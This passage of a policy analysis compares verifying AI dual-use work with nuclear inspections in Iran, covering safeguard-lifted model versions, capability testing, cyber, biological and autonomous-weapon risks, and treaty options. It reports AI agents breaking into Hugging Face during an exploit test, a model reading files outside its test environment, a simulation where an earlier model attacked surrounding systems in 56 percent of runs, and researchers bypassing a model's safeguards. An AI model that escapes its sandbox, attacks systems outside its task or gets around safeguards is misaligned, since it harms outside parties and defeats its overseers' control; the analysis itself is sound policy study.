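#### Whether anyone could test the stated purpose

Anthropic offers Mythos on the grounds that defenders have to find weaknesses before attackers do. The customer list is a good check on this, since a company that runs a power grid needs to secure it. Specification is also unusually helpful, because Anthropic lifts the safeguards one field at a time. In June it planned to give approved biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones still in place. The safeguards that a customer asks to have lifted should match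 its work, so a network security company would need to explain why it wanted the biology safeguards removed.

Timing is less useful, because records of use don't last. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on these models and deletes nearly all of it afterwards. The uranium particles at Varamin lasted far longer. An inspector asking how a customer used Mythos the previous year would probably have to rely on whatever records the customer had kept.

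The American government at first treated the two products alike. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either of them (Fortune, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it cut off everyone. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos, the less restricted version, for some American organizations it trusted, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable. This sequence makes sense, since the worry was that strangers could get around Fable's safeguards.

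#### The Pentagon's request

In a contract document from early 2026, the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the clause. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft, but that doesn't prove OpenAI wrong.

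There is an ordinary reason for such a request, since a model trained to be careful with the public may refuse to discuss explosives with a soldier whose job is to dispose of them. But "minimal refusal rates" is too broad a phrase to test this explanation. If the Pentagon had listed the subjects it needed answers on, an outsider could have compared the list with the stated need, as the IAEA compared Iran's detonators with Iran's account of accidents.

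### Testing dangerous capabilities

Testing whether a model could help with an attack requires trying to make it help with one. Testers often remove the safeguards first so they can measure what the model can do without classifiers blocking it. For the same reason, Anthropic measured some of the dangerous abilities of its September model on Mythos 5.1 or on the "helpful-only" version. Outside testers also received versions with and without training against harmful behavior.

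A record of such tests contains the tasks, the success rates and the tricks that got past the safeguards, all of which an attacker preparing an operation would want to know.

#### The Amazon report

The government's order of 12 June 2026 arose from a dispute over what one test meant. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and calls the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

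The government evidently saw the output as a national security problem, although its letter gave no details, while Anthropic described it as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Both descriptions fit, because the demonstration a programmer writes to prove that a flaw is serious is also an attacker's starting point for exploiting it.

Anthropic gave the same task to other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including a small one of its own, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the Amazon researchers had not unlocked a capability unique to Fable. This is a sensible test, much like checking whether a detonator is standard equipment in mining. But Anthropic had a stake in the result, since its main product was off the market at the time, so the test is worth repeating independently.

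Anthropic nonetheless trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and accepted that it would interrupt ordinary programming more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after the company added safeguards. The outcome doesn't show who was right about the test, since Anthropic had a strong reason to block the technique even if it was harmless.

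#### Why finding a test proves little

AI developers have an innocent reason to test their models for dangerous capabilities, whereas few people have one for running hydrodynamic experiments. Anthropic commits to such tests in its safety policy, and governments and outside companies run them too. If every careful developer and every serious attacker runs these tests, finding evidence of them doesn't change the odds of an attack. Finding a developer with a powerful model and no record of testing might be more worrying.

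Methods for defending AI models are also useful for attacking them. Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The scale scores how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, for how many tasks, how little effort an attack would then take, and how easily others could find the technique. Defenders would use the scores to decide what to fix first, but attackers could also use the first three to decide which jailbreaks to try.

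Some tests cause a small version of the harm they are meant to measure. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a weakness in its enclosed test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity.

#### What could separate defense from attack

The best evidence of purpose is what happens to the results. Defensive testers report a working technique to the developer, who fixes the problem, while attackers keep it to themselves. Amazon's technique, for example, was blocked within weeks. This is a form of the customer test, where the customer is whoever receives the findings.

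Specification helps a little in distinguishing testers from attackers. A tester who wants to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold can stop once the answer is clear, while an attacker needs a method that works reliably against a particular target. Timing is harder to use because a new model gives both a reason to start immediately, even though developers test before a release and attackers before an operation.

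The customer test is least helpful when the tester is a government. Anthropic has promised selected American agencies early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that the agencies can run their own tests before release. A government needs this access to judge whether a model is safe to sell. But the same government may also run offensive cyber operations, and the staff looking for weaknesses to exploit could read the same results as those looking for weaknesses to report. To apply the customer test, an outsider would have to know how strictly the government separates the two groups.

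### How the candidates compare

No official body has graded AI work on the four-class scale, and the placements in this table are editorial judgments. The table splits two of the candidates because each covers very different kinds of work.

| Activity | Class | Best check on a stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training general models on large numbers of chips | General capability | None, because the training serves every purpose |
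| Letting a model fire a weapon without a human decision | No other use | Specification: what the system allows the model to do |
| Fitting a model into a targeting system | Few other uses | Specification: uses that the contract permits or rules out |
| Fitting a model into supply, intelligence or office systems | Many other uses | Timing: which units received it first |
| Training on classified data in general | Many other uses | Specification: the tasks on which the buyer measures success |
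| Training on data about targets or weapon design | Few other uses | Specification: the same, with the choice of data |
| Specialized biological design tools | Many other uses | Customer: whether the buyer does medical research |
| Tooling for offensive cyber operations | Few other uses | Customer and timing: earlier permission from the target's owner |
| Offering a version with fewer safeguards | Many other uses | Customer and specification: whether the lifted safeguards match the work |
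| Testing dangerous capabilities | Many other uses | Customer: who receives the results and whether anyone fixes the problem |

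## Whether dangerous AI needs a weapons-specific step

Some of these candidates look a good deal like weapons work, but an AI system might become dangerous without anyone carrying out any of them. In that case inspectors could watch every one and still miss the danger. The argument against comparing AI with Iran's program runs as follows:

1. Enriched uranium is not a weapon until someone weaponizes it.
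2. General AI training can produce dangerous capability directly.
3. So AI development has no separate stage for inspectors to watch.

The first premise is true, although in Iran the separate stage was often very hard to see.

The second premise is ambiguous. A country with a stock of 60 percent uranium also has a dangerous capability, so the premise distinguishes AI from uranium enrichment only if it means that a trained model can cause grave harm with no further specialized work. The premise may also hold for only some harms, while the conclusion is about AI in general. Even if attackers could skip a weapons-specific step, it is worth watching for if most of them take it.

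It therefore makes sense to take each kind of harm separately and ask what someone still has to do once training is finished.

### Cyberattacks

The second premise has the most evidence in cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

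Astra scored 100 percent on one benchmark of this skill. The answers might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it defeated the defences of a hardened browser and operating system. These are OpenAI's claims about its own product, but it had some reason not to exaggerate, because the designation obliged it to add safeguards and restrict what customers could do.

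The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that spring. When testers told the model to attack and gave it network access, it carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. However, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

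In these tests, people still gave the model tools, access and an instruction. The tools need not be special. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who set the model to work overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Users provide the access and instructions when they use the model, so an inspector would not find them at the developer's offices.

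#### The Hugging Face incident

An AI system may attack a target that no one told it to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. In the test, a model receives descriptions of 898 real software flaws and has to exploit them, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

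The agents were therefore already developing exploits, in a deliberate exercise in attacking software, and had not turned to hacking from office work. But careful developers are supposed to run exercises of this kind, and an inspector who had found this one the day before would have seen a safety evaluation.

Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. It also says Astra was not involved. If both claims are right, a model below the Critical level caused the harm, and the outcome depended on how the company had confined the model.

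#### Where the skills came from

If a model could acquire these skills only through special training, inspectors could look for that training. Developers have given different accounts of where the skills came from.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws, and that this ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. In an experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The word "explicitly" does not rule out some security training, since a company that trains a model on a great deal of programming will probably include some security problems.

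GPT‑5.3‑Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities", according to the company's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). It was also the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, though OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution taken without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

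OpenAI did not say in its September announcement how much of Astra's ability came from training aimed at cybersecurity, and the published scores do not show it either. Astra scored 77.6 percent on a set of hacking challenges, against 67.4 percent for its predecessor. But the score on a general test of command-line work rose by more, from 64 to 77.3 percent, so general improvement could account for the whole gain in hacking.

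While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic also experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" its cybersecurity skills, ITPro reported. The commentator thezvi writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model is ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it in cybersecurity. This is only weak evidence that a developer can hold one skill back while others improve, because a proper test would compare Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without those methods.

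Outside researchers have checked how large the gain is but not where it came from. Epoch AI combines about 15 benchmarks and estimates that Mythos Preview is roughly seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a likely range of three to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. Companies using the model reported many more flaws than before, but they had also begun spending much more on the search. In curl, which is among the world's most heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

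Even a training program aimed at cybersecurity would not be weapons-specific, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Carlini and colleagues say the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting flaws also made it better at patching them.

The second premise is therefore close to true for cyberattacks. A developer can give a model serious offensive skills just by making it better at programming, and the remaining steps mostly concern who uses the model and for what.

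### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon requires physical work with living material, which a model can advise on but cannot do by itself. If the advice is not enough to make a beginner competent, the laboratory work is still a separate, weapons-specific step.

A randomized laboratory trial of 153 novices, reported in 2026, tested how much the advice helps. The researchers found no significant difference on the main outcome between participants who could use AI models from mid-2025 and those who could not.

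This is better evidence than a written exam, since a model can correctly answer questions about laboratory work without making anyone good at it. But the trial was too small to reliably rule out a moderate effect. If the groups were equal in size and the models doubled the success rate from 10 percent to 20 percent, then by the usual standard of significance, a trial with 153 people would miss the difference more than half the time.

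The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training. They may need only specific missing knowledge, which is what a model is best at supplying. Newer models have also surpassed the ones tested. OpenAI says it treated GPT-5.3-Codex and other recent models as High in biology and added safeguards, so it evidently does not rely on the difficulty of laboratory work alone.

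An attacker could try to avoid the physical work by paying a laboratory to do it. The attacker would then need less skill, but the laboratory's staff could ask questions and refuse the order.

So the second premise is probably still false for biology. This helps inspectors less than it could, because governments have never agreed to inspect the step that remains. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security agreements. Of these, the Biological Weapons Convention has the weakest verification, with no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program in breach of the convention until defectors exposed it. The United States rejected one proposed verification method because it feared for companies' proprietary information.

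Laboratory work is also a poor sign of a weapons program, since much of it resembles medical research. An inspector would have the same problem the IAEA had with Iran's detonators, but in an industry far larger than the detonator market.

### Autonomous weapons

A language model cannot fire a missile unless someone connects it to one. The developer of an autonomous weapon has to link the model to sensors and to the weapon, decide which targets it may attack, and remove or limit the human role in the decision to attack. The last step is necessary and has no purpose outside weapons, so the second premise is false here too.

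This integration may be much easier to hide than Project 111, whose missile engineers needed workshops and physical tests. Once an army has a system that recommends targets to a human operator, making it autonomous may require little more than changing the software that waits for approval. An autonomous vehicle and a supervised one could then differ only in a setting, which their owner could change after the inspectors had left.

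However, before an army relies on an autonomous weapon, its commanders will want to see it work, train troops alongside it and write rules for its use. These activities leave more traces than the setting does, though other governments may not see them until the weapon is nearly ready.

A treaty could also try to make such weapons safer without banning them. Baker gives the example of a rule that large models used in autonomous weapons must undergo training to reduce unintended behavior. Inspectors would first have to know which models the army was using, which an army has good reasons to keep secret.

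### Loss of control

In the other cases, a person wants to do harm and the model makes it easier. Loss of control means an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. This can happen without anyone weaponizing the model, so looking for weapons work would not reveal the danger.

OpenAI says Astra could cause severe cyber harm if a malicious person used it or if the model itself took unauthorized actions. The second could happen inside the company before any customer has access. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore requires safeguards while the company is developing a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release the model.

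After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It held back larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links both the incident and Astra's early results to growing risks from increasingly capable AI. Iran's case has no equivalent, because uranium at Natanz could not leave the plant on its own.

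The general capability is the concern because customers pay for most of the qualities that make a model hard to control. They want it to plan, work for hours without supervision and find ways around obstacles. A developer can't remove these abilities and still have the product.

But a capable model causes a loss of control only if it is also inclined to exceed its instructions and has the opportunity to do so. OpenAI tested for this inclination with a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted such an attack in 56 percent of the tests with its production safeguards off, while the more capable Astra never attempted one.

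This suggests that a model's inclinations need not get worse as its abilities grow. But it is one simulation, designed and run by the company that was preparing to sell the model, and Astra might behave differently if tempted in a different way. An outside inspector could usefully ask for such tests and check how well the company isolates its agents. The inspector would be looking for missing safeguards, as at an ordinary chemical plant, and would not need to find a secret project.

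#### Automated AI research

Automated AI research might still be separable from general training. If AI systems did most of the work of designing better AI systems, capabilities could grow faster than people could check them. A regulator worried about loss of control might therefore watch for such automation and leave general training alone.

Developers measure AI self-improvement separately from other dangerous capabilities. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in both cybersecurity and biology, but judged that it did not reach the High level for self-improvement.

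Yet OpenAI also called it the first of its models that was "instrumental in creating itself". According to the company, researchers used early versions to debug the training run, engineers used them to fix problems with the launch, and a data scientist used them to analyze test results. These are ordinary software tasks, done in this case for an AI company.

Automated research at that stage fails most of the four tests. Its individual tasks have many other uses, outsiders cannot easily observe them, and the work is spread across teams that are all building the same product. Automated research also may not be necessary for a loss of control, since people could build an uncontrollable system without it.

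A later stage might be easier to recognize. A project in which AI systems chose their own experiments and ran them on a large share of a company's chips would need a budget, permissions and someone to approve it. A rule could require the company to report such a project and keep a human in charge. But the research would still have many legitimate uses, including making AI safe, so finding such a project would be more like finding a large enrichment plant than a neutron initiator.

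### When states can control a dual-use technology

If general training can itself be dangerous, governments may have to restrict it without waiting for a weapons-specific step. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have a theory of when agreements on dual-use technology are possible. In all arms control, inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they learn other secrets. They argue that the severity of this problem depends on two features of the technology.

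Inspecting a technology depends on its distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and its integration, or how widely armies and industry use it. Inspectors need to look more closely when military use is hard to distinguish, and a close look reveals more information unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
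| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: the best prospects | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: hardly any agreements |

A technology can move between these groups, as missiles did. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Military and space rockets then used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets had grown larger and stood at well-known sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

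The theory also helps explain why Iran and other states accepted inspectors. Civilian and military enrichment look alike, so inspectors have to go inside the plants. But a nuclear plant is fairly isolated, so a visitor learns little there about the country's tanks or other industries.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst group. Any sign that a system was military would lie deep in its code, and inspectors who read the code might learn about many other weapons and products. They therefore think controls on AI capabilities will fail even if governments agree on the dangers.

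This explains well why inspecting AI software would be difficult, but such a firm forecast is open to doubt. The theory rests on a study of 24 technologies, all of them weapons or vehicles for weapons. The study left out technologies that only improve other weapons, and general-purpose AI looks more like one of those. The pattern is also a little less clear than it seems, because the theory predicts no agreement on biological weapons, yet the Biological Weapons Convention exists. It is counted as support for the theory on the grounds that it works badly.

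A more basic objection is that an agreement need not distinguish military from civilian AI. The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enrichment regardless of purpose. If a treaty limited all training runs above a certain size, an inspector would only have to measure their size. Disclosure would still be a problem, because companies and armies would fear that inspections could expose their secrets.

### What an agreement could restrict

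Proposals differ in whether they would restrict training, particular research, or uses.

#### Computing power and training

Baker's 2023 study is an early and detailed case for restricting the training of AI models that require thousands of specialized chips. Baker suggests verifying the rules through mechanisms built into the chips, and argues that the main obstacles could be reduced to a level that states have managed before. For example, companies would have to reveal where their data centers are, but nearly all states disclose their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

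That conclusion was conditional on engineers first developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. It also required governments to set up a limited inspection system early, so that they could expand it quickly when they wanted to. Baker noted that the strongest nuclear inspection systems had all grown out of weaker ones and had no known major failures, though successful cheating would not appear in the record.

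The great advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on finding a weapons-specific step. It could cover loss of control and cyberattacks together. It has at least three weaknesses:

- It restricts the benefits along with the dangers. If Mythos Preview's offensive skills came from general improvement, a limit strict enough to prevent them would also have prevented the improvement in programming.

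- A fixed limit on computing power loses its force as developers learn to train equally capable models with less. Baker suggested updating the threshold, but below a certain size the chips would be too few and too ordinary to track.

- A limit on measured capability needs a reliable measurement. One of Baker's example rules would stop a training run once the model's cyber skills passed a set level on an objective benchmark. Astra's perfect score on one such benchmark was hard to interpret, because the model might already have seen the answers. An inspectorate would have to replace its tests about as often as companies replaced their models.

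#### Named research

Governments could instead list forbidden work, as Section T of the nuclear deal did. For AI, the list might include training a model specifically to attack computer systems, or letting AI systems conduct large research projects without human control. Ordinary developers would lose little, and inspectors who found a listed project would not have to guess its purpose.

Evidence from cybersecurity is a serious problem for banning specific kinds of training. If, as Anthropic says, nobody trained Mythos Preview to attack, a ban on such training would not have covered it. A ban on training models to find flaws would have covered GPT-5.3-Codex but also deprived defenders of a useful tool.

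A positive duty on developers to suppress certain skills in general products might work better. Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.7 suggests that governments could impose such a duty and test whether developers had complied. This would help only with products that outsiders can test, and a government that wanted the skills for itself could keep a version of the model that still had them.

Lists also go out of date. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, decide by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues record accusations that Russia has blocked attempts to update the lists. AI methods change much faster than most of the goods on those lists, so a single government that blocked updates could make a research ban obsolete within a year or two.

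Research is also hard to observe. A few people can test an idea on a modest number of chips before anyone commits to a large training run, much as Iran's physicists could reportedly model a bomb without leaving physical traces for inspectors to sample.

#### Uses

Vaynman and Volpe recommend that governments manage behavior where they cannot control capabilities. For example, an agreement might forbid weapons that select and kill people without a human decision, or cyberattacks on hospitals. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is a precedent. It prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which was what other countries could most easily see, but did not prohibit possessing them.

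Rules on use fit the evidence about cyberattacks fairly well, because the purpose usually becomes clear only when someone picks a target. They also require no access to a company's code. But, as Vaynman and Volpe accept, other states can respond only after the damage is done. A victim may also be unable to prove who was responsible, and for an engineered disease, waiting for the first violation would be intolerable.

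Companies can enforce some rules on use earlier by refusing requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards may catch some of the rest. But an attacker can keep trying, and a government with its own copy of a model can run it without the safeguards.

Rules on use protect least against loss of control, because they work by deterring people, and when a developer loses control of a system, no person has chosen the harmful act. Governments could still hold the developer responsible for failing to contain its system. But to prevent the accident, they would have to set conditions on training and internal testing, which brings back the problem of getting inspectors into the places that companies and armies most want to protect.
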